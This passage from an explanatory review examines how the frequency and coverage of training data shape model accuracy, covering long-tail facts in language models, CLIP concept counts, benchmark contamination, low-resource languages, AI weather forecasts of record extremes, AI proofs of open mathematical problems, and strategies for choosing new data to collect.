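In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared how accurately language models answer factual questions with how many training documents mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used name-recognition software to process 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora. The models had between 125 million and 176 billion parameters.

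Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents, meaning those that mention both names in a fact, such as Dante and Florence. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. Counts of documents that mention only one of the names predicted accuracy less well, and they did not correlate with it among facts whose two names appeared together fewer than five times.

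Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five datasets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. An example counted only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the image. They tested 24 models that generate images from text and ten CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and can classify a photograph by picking the class name that fits it best. CLIP's average accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a concept's count, whatever the dataset or model design.

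More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Across 40 CLIP models, accuracy on this test was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, but the gap was smaller for larger models.

### What a log-linear curve means

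A log-linear curve has the form

accuracy = a + b·log₁₀(n),

where n is the number of relevant training examples. Each tenfold increase in n adds b to the accuracy. BLOOM gained about 30 points between 10 and 10,000 documents, which is three tenfold steps, so b is about 10 points. At that rate, going from 25% to 35% takes 90 more documents, from 35% to 45% takes 900 more, and from 45% to 55% takes 9,000 more. The line cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

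By the same formula, doubling the number of documents about every fact would add only 3 points. Switching to a different web corpus may not help much either, because the same things tend to be rare across corpora. Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the document counts in their five corpora.

These calculations assume that frequency causes the difference in accuracy. The curve compares different facts in one model, so it does not show how adding documents about one fact would change accuracy on that fact.

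### Whether frequency is the cause

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether rare facts are simply harder, using human answers to another set of questions. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare questions are not harder to understand. But these people had the background text in front of them, so rare facts could still be harder to learn.

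Retraining gives better evidence that frequency affects accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained another without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had few, which the first model mostly got wrong.

Like the experiments that withheld storms, this one compares training on some examples with training on none, so it does not measure the effect of going from 100 documents to 1,000. The deletions also removed about 30% of the corpus and shortened training by the same amount, and there was no control model trained with a random 30% of the corpus removed.

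Udandarao and colleagues tested another explanation, that models do well on common concepts because the training set contains images very similar to the test images. They removed the 50 million most similar images from a set of 200 million and retrained CLIP. Accuracy dropped substantially, but it still rose with the logarithm of the concept's count in the training data.

The counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained some. Counting names also misses documents that express a fact in other words. In the image datasets, the image and caption shared no identified concept in between 5% and 36% of pairs. Such random errors usually make a relationship look weaker, so they are unlikely to have created the curve.

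Developers of the strongest models rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to estimate frequency from public corpora or from signs of popularity such as page views.

### Rare facts in newer models

Accuracy still rises with frequency in recent models with open training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a small language model, and found that its accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on those with 1–5.

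In the largest models, the difficulty with rare facts may have shifted from storing them to retrieving them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text preceding it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it without the text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts.

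The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. "Reasoning" means the model generates intermediate text before it answers.

| Measure | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts known without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts known with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

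Reasoning helped most with the rare facts, which would be surprising if the model had never learned them. However, the test of storage was so easy that most scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference between common and rare facts. Facts in Wikipedia are also fairly prominent, so the result may not hold for rarer ones.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for rarer material in web pages that standard quality filters discard. They asked 32 models 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best model, Kimi K3, gave at least one documented answer and no wrong ones on almost 98% of the questions, but gave every documented answer on only 52%.

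Models were more likely to give both answers when more documents supported the less common one. Support for the more common answer mainly predicted whether they gave any correct answer. Models can therefore omit a rare account even when its subject is well covered. Such an omission is not always a fault, because some rarer accounts may be mistakes in the sources. Pan and colleagues counted documents in a public corpus, which may differ from what each model was trained on.

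These results make an earlier forecast look too pessimistic. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend in BLOOM's accuracy and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B has. Elsewhere in the paper they give the estimate as 10¹⁵. The newer studies used different questions, so they do not test the forecast directly.

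### New combinations of familiar objects

No corpus can contain every combination of objects, so it matters whether a model needs to have seen a combination in training or only the individual objects. Two studies of CLIP suggest different answers.

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on images whose objects had all appeared in training, but never all together. CLIP matched captions to these images about as well as to images of familiar combinations. Its success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' individual counts in the training data. For two objects with counts of 10,000 and 100, this mean is √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000, so one rare object lowers it considerably.

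Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the pairing matters too. They measured it with pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log[p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of captions that contain both words. It is zero if the words appear together as often as chance predicts and negative if they appear together less often. Because the formula divides by each word's own frequency, two common words can have a low PMI.

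Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an object to be identified alongside another object. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than for the 5% with the lowest. Pasting small pictures of other objects into real photographs produced a similar gap of 10 points. Larger models barely narrowed the gap on the generated images. Further training on edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs, but made little difference on the generated images.

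The results may disagree because the tasks differed. Wiedemer and colleagues gave CLIP a caption that could name several of the objects, while Qu and Xie asked it to identify one object next to an unexpected one. CLIP may recognise both objects well enough to find the right picture, yet still rely on an object's usual surroundings when it has to identify one. The two groups also defined "new" differently. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a set of three objects as new even if every pair within it was familiar.

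### Test material hidden in the training data

A model can appear to generalise if its training corpus contains copies of the test data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that large training sets usually contained identical copies of less than 3% of benchmark images, and near-identical copies of up to 7%.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied CLIP's accuracy on a set of drawings used to test models on images unlike photographs. CLIP classified 35% of the drawings correctly when its training data contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when the data contained a copy. They then removed every training image that was more similar to a test image than anything in ImageNet was, and retrained CLIP. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, so near-copies do not explain most of CLIP's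 success.

Removing the near-copies still left many other drawings in the training data, so that region of the input space was sparser but not empty. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed all the drawings by training CLIP only on natural images. This model did much worse on drawings and other artistic renditions than one trained on an equally large sample that included some.

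Overlap is harder to find in text, because a training example can contain a test problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, and found equivalents of every problem in one programming benchmark and 76% of the problems in another. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

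Researchers trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half with no reworded versions in the data. When the reworded duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimated for the real corpus, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10–11 points.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that such gains are specific to the benchmark, because scores on a related test did not improve. But that test was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to chance, so a real improvement might not have shown up in the scores. The size of the effect also varied, and on one of the programming benchmarks, reworded versions raised accuracy on unseen problems by only 7 points.

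### Uneven coverage of languages

English makes up about 41% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, while Fijian makes up about 0.0001%. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived on a scale from 0 to 1. A language's average score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl. German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Going by these two languages alone, each tenfold increase in share adds about 0.12 to the score.

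The correlation was about as strong among Indo-European languages as among the rest, so language family does not explain it, although languages unlike English might be harder to translate for other reasons. Maltese was an exception, scoring about 0.74 despite its tiny share. Burkert and colleagues suggest that it benefits from high-quality translated texts because it is an official language of the European Union. They also report that the penalty for languages with little data is shrinking in newer models.

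Other tasks follow the same pattern. *ALEE* (2026) found that languages with more pretraining data tend to get better text embeddings. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), models took a grammar test on which guessing would score 50%. They scored 60–69% in the languages with the least data and about 30–35 points higher in the languages with the most.

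*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested the cause of this pattern by training models with different shares of English. When the total amount of text was fixed, raising English to half or more made the models worse at predicting text in other languages, although their benchmark scores held up. When the amount of non-English text was fixed instead, adding English until it reached 60% of the total did no harm. The amount of data in a language therefore seems to matter more than its share, just as the number of known faults mattered more than the imbalance ratio in tests of anomaly detectors.

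### What looking things up changes

A model that can search documents can answer questions about facts it has not learned. When Kandpal and colleagues gave language models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy improved most on rare facts, which became easier than common ones. Supplying three passages from a keyword search also helped most with rare facts, although the search was slightly less likely to find the right passage for those facts.

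In *NanoKnow*, nanochat was more accurate on questions whose answers were common in its training data, even when it was given supporting text. Kandpal and colleagues found the opposite. Familiarity with an answer may help some models use the supporting text.

The newer tests of rare facts did not let models search, so they probably understate what the same models could answer with a search tool. When a model has one, coverage depends on both its training data and the documents it can search. An archive of maintenance reports could help the pump's operators recognise a cracked impeller from the single recorded case, but they could not learn from it how the pump vibrates at 90% load if nobody has measured that.

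## How models perform on real cases unlike their training data

Researchers choose what to leave out of the training data in removal experiments, but in real use the gaps are accidental, and people often discover them only when the model fails. Weather forecasting is a good place to study such failures because every forecast can later be checked against measurements, and the weather regularly goes beyond anything in the archives.

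### Weather records set in 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which most AI weather models are trained. They counted any later value beyond those limits as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can produce many records because each cell is counted separately, twice a day.

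By this definition, a case requires extrapolation if at least one variable is outside its past range for that place and month. A record February temperature in Siberia may be ordinary there in April. Some records also lie inside the support of the training distribution, because the training years will have missed some possible values by chance. In a stable climate, any given year has a 1 in 40 chance of beating the highest value of 39 other years.

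The study tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, against HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost every lead time. The gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

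Average scores could not have shown this, because only about one in 1,100 temperature cases was a heat record. The AI models also forecast too few records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, mostly because they predicted heat records too cool and cold records too warm. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's error was nearly constant for cold records, and it had only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind.

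### What choosing cases by their outcome does to a test

A test restricted to days that turned out to be extreme favours models that predict extremes too often, since it never counts their false alarms. It also makes good forecasts look biased. Suppose that, given everything known two days ahead, the temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The best single forecast, in the sense of the smallest squared error, is always 38°C. On the days that break the record, it is too low:

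| Days included | Average temperature | Average error of the 38°C forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38.0°C | 0 |
| Record broken | 41.1°C | 3.1°C too low |
| Record broken by at least 2°C | 42.7°C | 4.7°C too low |
| Record broken by at least 4°C | 44.6°C | 6.6°C too low |

GraphCast and similar models are trained to minimise squared error or something close to it, so they learn to predict the average outcome. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that the growing errors don't prove that AI models cannot extrapolate, because the error grows almost linearly with the margin even when nothing is wrong with the forecast.

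Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They reported errors over all days alongside errors on records, which showed that HRES did not succeed on records by making extreme forecasts on ordinary days too. They also compared precision and recall, which together account for false alarms, after shifting each model's forecasts up or down by a range of amounts. HRES had higher precision than the AI models at the same recall. Finally, they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using only those where both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for operational use predicted a record. This left far fewer cases, but HRES still had smaller errors.

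The selection effect cannot by itself explain why HRES did better. HRES forecasts one physically possible outcome, whereas the AI models forecast an average. If that outcome were a random draw from the bell curve in the example, it would also average 38°C on the record days, and its typical error would be larger. HRES must therefore have had better information about the peaks, a general tendency to forecast extremes, or an advantage in how the study measured the true values.

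The choice of reference data matters a great deal for temperature. Zhang and colleagues scored the standard AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather when each forecast starts. This is common practice, and HRES was also ahead when they scored both it and the operational AI models against the ECMWF analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid for forecasts two days ahead, scoring every model against the same reference. On heat and cold records, all three AI models beat HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES beat them when it was the ECMWF analysis. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so the evidence of a real weakness in the AI models is stronger for wind.

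Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, measured how much information about extremes the same forecasts contain. If a model reliably predicts 38°C before a 41°C day and 36°C before a 38°C day, a user can correct it. They converted every model's forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method, which assumes only that a higher forecast should mean a higher expected outcome, and scored the probabilities on all days, not only extreme ones. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, including at thresholds set by past records. However, the method fits its correction to the same year it is scored on, so the result shows what an ideal correction could achieve. A forecaster would have to fit the correction to earlier years, which contain few or no comparable records.

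### Newer models on newer records

*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Leonardo Olivetti, a weather researcher not involved in the study by Zhang and colleagues, describing the three AI models as an "older generation". Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes from which users can read off the probability of a record. Zhang and colleagues expected the newer models to have similar trouble, since they learn from the same historical data.

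That expectation looks wrong for heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts for all of 2022 from two of Google DeepMind's ensemble models with those from ECMWF's physics ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than any member of the physics ensemble predicted. The figure was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, also known as FGN, and 11–21% for WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so a correctable bias caused much of the problem. Both AI models still had better scores than the corrected ensemble for the probability of a record.

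Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the ranking, but the gap was smaller. At the stations, about half of the records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Results against ERA5 were mixed. ERA5 and the ECMWF analysis often differ on which cases are records. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases and the ECMWF analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both.

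Wessel and colleagues defined records by the years up to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021. Some of the "records" may therefore have had equals in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by using records from 1979–2021, and they tested four AI ensembles against the physics ensemble in 2022. Their main score covers all days but counts only the part of each forecast beyond a threshold, so it penalises both missed records and false alarms. They set the threshold at the old record, then moved it further out in units of how much the monthly extreme normally varies from year to year. The table shows the AI models' scores for forecasts two days ahead, measured against ERA5:

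| Kind of record | Threshold at the old record | Threshold two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% better than physics | 55–62% better |
| Cold | 34–41% better | 20–42% better |
| Wind | Three models 16–19% better, one 29% worse | The same three better, the fourth 37% worse |

The growing lead on heat is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 cases in the whole year were beyond the further heat threshold, and some of those probably belong to the same heatwave. The physics ensemble predicted such extremes about eight times as often as they happened, so the AI models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 actual cases, WeatherNext 2's overall forecast was 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. The cold results are more convincing, because WeatherNext 2's average penalty was about half the physics ensemble's in the 203 cases beyond the further cold threshold.

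The AI models' advantage shrank with lead time everywhere. Ten days ahead, two of the three models that had done well on wind were slightly worse than physics models at the further threshold. In their review of 73 papers, Messori and colleagues still rate physics models as better at predicting record-breaking weather, but only a handful of those papers address records, mostly for single-forecast models. Given the newer results, it is hard to defend a general claim that AI models fail beyond past records, but it is still unclear how well they predict the most extreme events, especially wind.

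### Tropical storms in 2025

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the newer models, FGN and an operational version of GenCast, on tropical storms from 2025 that reached hurricane strength. Each model produced 49 forecasts per storm, each 15 days long. The researchers turned each model's predicted positions into a map of probability density and checked the density along the storm's actual path.

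Of 53 storms, 41 had enough predictions from every model to compare. FGN did better than the physics ensemble on about 90% of those 41, and GenCast did better on 78%. FGN was also better at locating the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure. But both AI models underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics ensemble's average error was below 10%.

These storms test how models handle sparse data more than missing data, because the training archive includes decades of hurricanes, though they make up a tiny share of it. In the FourCastNet removal experiment, the networks also predicted storms' paths better than their strength. Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms that they already knew had become hurricanes, so their test doesn't measure how often the models predict hurricanes that never form.

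The weak winds may come from the training labels, because ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of tropical storms. FGN and GenCast trained first on ERA5 and then on the stronger winds of the ECMWF analysis, but their predicted storms stayed closer in strength to ERA5's. The predicted winds and pressures still varied together realistically, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the ECMWF analysis. A model would produce this combination of realistic structure and weak winds if it had accurately reproduced its labels, or if it had trained on too few intense storms.

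Messori and colleagues describe other events in which AI models correctly predicted the place and time but not the strength. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States and set records for sudden falls in temperature. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted its arrival better than operational physics models, which moved the front too slowly. However, the AI models did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast across the front. The researchers who studied the event suggest that the AI models gave the front the typical speed of past fronts. If so, this reliance on typical behaviour improved the timing but also made the predicted front too weak.

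### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports 144 mm of rain at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, which averages over larger areas, rainfall around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for the same area in the AI models' training data was 33 mm.

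Sun and colleagues found that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, predicted a peak of more than 50 mm five days ahead, and that GraphCast predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. Neither model's forecasts levelled off at the local record. ECMWF's physics model also forecast the storm well, so the AI models' success here does not show that they are better than physics models.

The storm was unusual mainly because southerly wind and humidity were both so high at once. Each had been as high in Dubai before, but never at the same time, and together they carried a large amount of moisture north. Only counting how often high values of the two occurred together would have revealed this gap in the training data. However, the data contained many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere's middle latitudes.

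Sun and colleagues therefore attribute the success to translocation, and they found no sign that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. In their tests, the rain that GraphCast and AIFS predicted at Dubai depended on conditions far beyond the region, which makes learning from distant storms possible but does not prove that it happened. Further training on altered data also supported translocation. The models did poorly even on some events that were merely rare worldwide, which is hard to reconcile with a general ability to go beyond their data.

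### AI proofs of open mathematical problems

The strongest evidence that models can go beyond their training data comes from mathematics. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is that if a polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another, and the determinant that measures its local stretching is a non-zero constant, then another polynomial map can undo it. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. This conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*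 (October 2026).

Nobody had these answers before, so no training set contained them, and models can therefore do more than repeat what they have seen. But training data can lack an answer and still cover similar problems. A large model's training data probably include a great deal of published work on polynomials, determinants and approximation, and perhaps many failed attempts at the same problems. A proof can be new as a whole while every step uses a familiar technique, just as the program-writing networks produced unfamiliar behaviour from familiar structures. Moshkovitz's remark suggests that the Unique Games proof did more than rearrange known arguments, but even a new construction can have familiar parts. Outsiders cannot check what a company's unpublished training data covered.

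Search may also account for some of the success. If a model finds a correct answer with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 50,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one success. A success is useful only if it can be told apart from the failures, which is often possible in mathematics. Checking a proposed counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture only requires multiplying out the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify a version of the Unique Games proof line by line. But a weather forecaster with 50,000 different forecasts for tomorrow cannot tell today which one is right.

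Blind search alone, however, does not explain how the model found the counterexample. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Something in the model must have made good candidates far more likely than chance. We cannot tell from the counterexample itself whether that was a new idea or a fortunate combination of old ones. Researchers could investigate this with a removal experiment, retraining the model without one branch of mathematics and giving it the same problem.

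Famous successes are also selected for their outcome, so they don't show how reliably a model solves open problems. To estimate that, researchers would need to fix a list of problems in advance and count the failures.

A more basic difference between mathematics and the pump is that a model can in principle reach a mathematical answer by reasoning. The definitions of a determinant and a polynomial fix the answer in every case, including cases nobody has examined. The pump's vibration at 90% load depends on facts about its mounting and bearings that may not be in any record. A model may have no way to work out those facts, even if it can settle a decades-old conjecture.

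### Why an observed failure rarely reveals its cause

A model may do badly on an unusual case because its training data lacked similar cases, but the model's design, poor labels or a change in conditions can produce the same error. The failure alone does not show which of these caused it, although comparing models and datasets can sometimes narrow down the causes.

The Dubai storm shows that a model's design affects how well it forecasts events unlike its training data. FuXi, like GraphCast and AIFS, was trained on ERA5, and it predicted the storm's timing and location. But five days ahead, it forecast peak rainfall below the previous local maximum of 33 mm. None of the three models had a comparable storm near Dubai in its training data, so that gap alone cannot explain why only FuXi fell so far short. A gap in one region's data also does less harm to a model whose design helps it learn from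 other regions.

For tropical storms, the effects of poor labels and too few examples are hard to separate, because the strongest storms are both the rarest and the ones for which accurate ERA5 winds matter most. Researchers could retrain a model on the same storms with better wind measurements. If its peak winds became realistic, the original labels were the cause, but if they stayed weak, the number of intense storms or the model's design would be a more likely cause.

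The climate had also warmed. In a stable climate, heat and cold records should be about equally common, but in 2020 there were about five times as many heat records as cold records. A test on those records therefore combines unfamiliar values with a warmer climate, in which the weather may also develop differently. The AI models' good average scores for 2020 suggest that the warming had not made them worse in general, but do not rule out a larger effect on the hottest days.

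The pump's engineers would face the same uncertainty if they raised the load to 90% and the monitor began to miss faults. The monitor's training data includes no records from that load, but the pump has also aged since the engineers collected the data, and the maintenance staff may have logged some past faults under the wrong date. The engineers could run the pump at 60% load again. If the monitor now misses faults there too, the missing high-load records don't fully explain the misses. The engineers could also correct the labels, or train a different kind of model on the same records.

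Retraining the monitor with new records from 90% load would test the missing-data explanation most directly. But those records would also be more recent, and probably more carefully labelled, than the old ones. To find out whether the load mattered, the engineers would need to train a second monitor with the same number of new records from loads the old data already covered.

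## Trials of better data collection

Collecting records from 90% load is also the most direct way to fix the pump's monitor. But new data costs money, and some of it helps much more than the rest. Researchers have tried several ways to decide what to collect, although few of their trials change only one thing at a time.

### A procedure for closing a gap

The engineers should first write down the conditions in which the monitor will work. For example, the operators may plan to run the pump at up to 90% load and expect it to spend 10% of its time above 80%. The engineers should then list the factors that could change the readings. Load and speed are obvious, but liquid temperature, bearing age and the pump's mounting may matter too. Counting examples will not reveal a gap in any factor they leave off the list.

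The next step is to measure the gaps. The planned range adds ten cells to the grid of load and speed, and none of them contains data. The cells above 90% load are also empty, but the engineers can ignore them because the plan excludes them. Someone who knows the pump should also check that it can run at the load and speed of each of the ten cells.

The engineers then collect, say, 60 records in each cell, 50 for training and 10 for testing. Records from a single afternoon would share the same temperature and bearings, so the engineers should spread the collection over several runs and reserve whole runs for testing. After retraining the monitor, they test it on the reserved high-load runs. They also repeat the test at the old loads, in case performance there has fallen.

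These 600 records fill the empty cells and let the monitor learn what healthy operation looks like above 80% load, which should reduce false alarms. But at a fault rate of 1%, they include only about six faults. Collecting 50 naturally occurring faults at high load would take about 5,000 records.

### Filling the most gaps with the fewest examples

A single record can fill several gaps. Suppose the engineers add liquid temperature to the grid and find four uncovered patterns: high load with hot liquid, high load with low speed, low speed with hot liquid, and medium load with cold liquid. A record at high load and low speed with hot liquid covers the first three, so two kinds of record are enough to cover all four.

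Asudeh and colleagues prove that finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so they use a greedy method. It picks the combination of values that matches the most uncovered patterns, crosses those patterns off, and repeats until none is left. The resulting set can be larger than the smallest one, by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. Experts supply rules that exclude impossible combinations and decide how specific a pattern can be and still be worth covering.

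One trial applied the method to 6,889 criminal records, described by sex, age, race and marital status. The data had 65 maximal uncovered patterns, which are the most general combinations of values shared by fewer than 10 people. Nineteen of these specified only two attributes. For example, the data included only two widowed Hispanic people. To cover every realistic pair of values, the method selected five kinds of record to collect, including divorced people from the "other races" category.

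In a separate experiment, Asudeh and colleagues tested whether filling a gap in the training data improves predictions. The reoffending model described earlier, a decision tree, did worse than guessing for Hispanic women when its training data contained none. They added records of up to 80 Hispanic women, 20 at a time, and tested the model on 20 others. Accuracy for this group improved, with smaller gains after about 40 had been added. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout, so it did not show the model's poor performance for this group or the later improvement.

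The 80 women made up only about 1% of the training data, so the improvement cannot be due to the dataset's larger size. However, the curve is rough because each of the 20 test cases changes accuracy by five percentage points. The experiment supports filling gaps, but it doesn't show that the greedy method is better than a simpler one, because the greedy method wasn't used to choose the women.

The greedy method also treats all patterns as equally important and all records as equally expensive. For the pump, a combination that occurs once a year would count as much as one that occurs every day.

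### Dividing a fixed budget between groups

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, take a group's importance into account. They model the error on group g as

error_g ≈ σ_g²·n_g^(−p) + τ_g²·n^(−q) + δ_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number from all groups. Only the group's own examples reduce the first term, while examples from any group reduce the second. No amount of data reduces δ_g.

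Rolf and colleagues fitted the model to two groups in each of five datasets. Every time, the exponent for the total count (q) was larger than the exponent for the group's own count (p), the reverse of what one might expect. The size of each term also matters. For photographs of animals and vehicles, τ, which scales the term for the total, was close to zero, so examples from the other group hardly helped. For book reviews, both counts mattered. Quite different constants can fit the same results, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the individual values.

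Suppose the aim is the lowest average error in use, and group g accounts for a share γ_g of use. At the best split, one more example brings the same benefit whichever group it comes from. If p is the same for every group, each group's share of the training data should then be proportional to

(γ_g·σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)).

The second term of the model drops out because the total is fixed.

For the pump, assume that the engineers are building a new dataset of 2,000 records, that 10% of use is at high load, and that σ² = 1 and p = 0.5 for both high and lower loads. The formula gives 0.1^(2/3) = 0.215 for high load and 0.9^(2/3) = 0.932 for lower loads, so high load should get 0.215/1.147, or about 19% of the records. The table shows the first term of the error for three ways of splitting the records:

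| Share of records from high load | Error term, high load | Error term, lower loads | Average over use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (its share of use) | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.0283 |
| 19% (lowest average) | 0.051 | 0.025 | 0.0275 |
| 50% (equal split) | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.0316 |

Going from 10% to 19% improves the average by only 3% but reduces the high-load term by 27%. Rolf and colleagues similarly found in their experiments that overall error hardly changed over a wide middle range of splits, while the errors of individual groups could change considerably.

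The best split depends on the assumed constants. If σ² were four times as large at high load, the high-load share would rise from 19% to 37%. Dividing γ_g·σ_g² by the price of a record accounts for cost. If a high-load record cost eight times as much as any other, the engineers should collect a quarter as many high-load records, relative to the rest, as they would at equal prices.

The best choice of new records also depends on the existing data. The pump already has 10,000 records from lower loads. With the original constants, a high-load record remains the better choice until there are about 2,300 high-load records, so if 2,000 new records are to be collected, they should all be at high load.

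The formula does not work for a group with no data. Rolf and colleagues assume a minimum group size, which ranged from 50 to 2,500 examples in their fits, and the model may not hold below it. The engineers would therefore need a pilot sample collected at high load to estimate σ² and p.

Rolf and colleagues tested this approach on reviews of history and fantasy books. From a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of each genre, they estimated the constants and calculated the split that should minimise the error of the worse-off group. They then drew new training sets of one to eight times the size of the pilot. The calculated split gave a lower error for the worse-off group, averaged over ten trials, than either an equal split or the population's proportions, and it did not raise the overall error. Results varied noticeably between trials, and they tested the approach on only this dataset.

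They also found that reweighting the existing data helped most when a group had a very small share of it, but that it improved accuracy less than collecting a well-chosen mix did.

### Groups that gain little from more data

For some groups, a larger share of the training data does not improve a model's performance. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of fixed size while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. On chest X-rays, a model did equally well on older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. But on images of skin lesions, leaving out all the images from one source reduced accuracy on that source by almost 10%.

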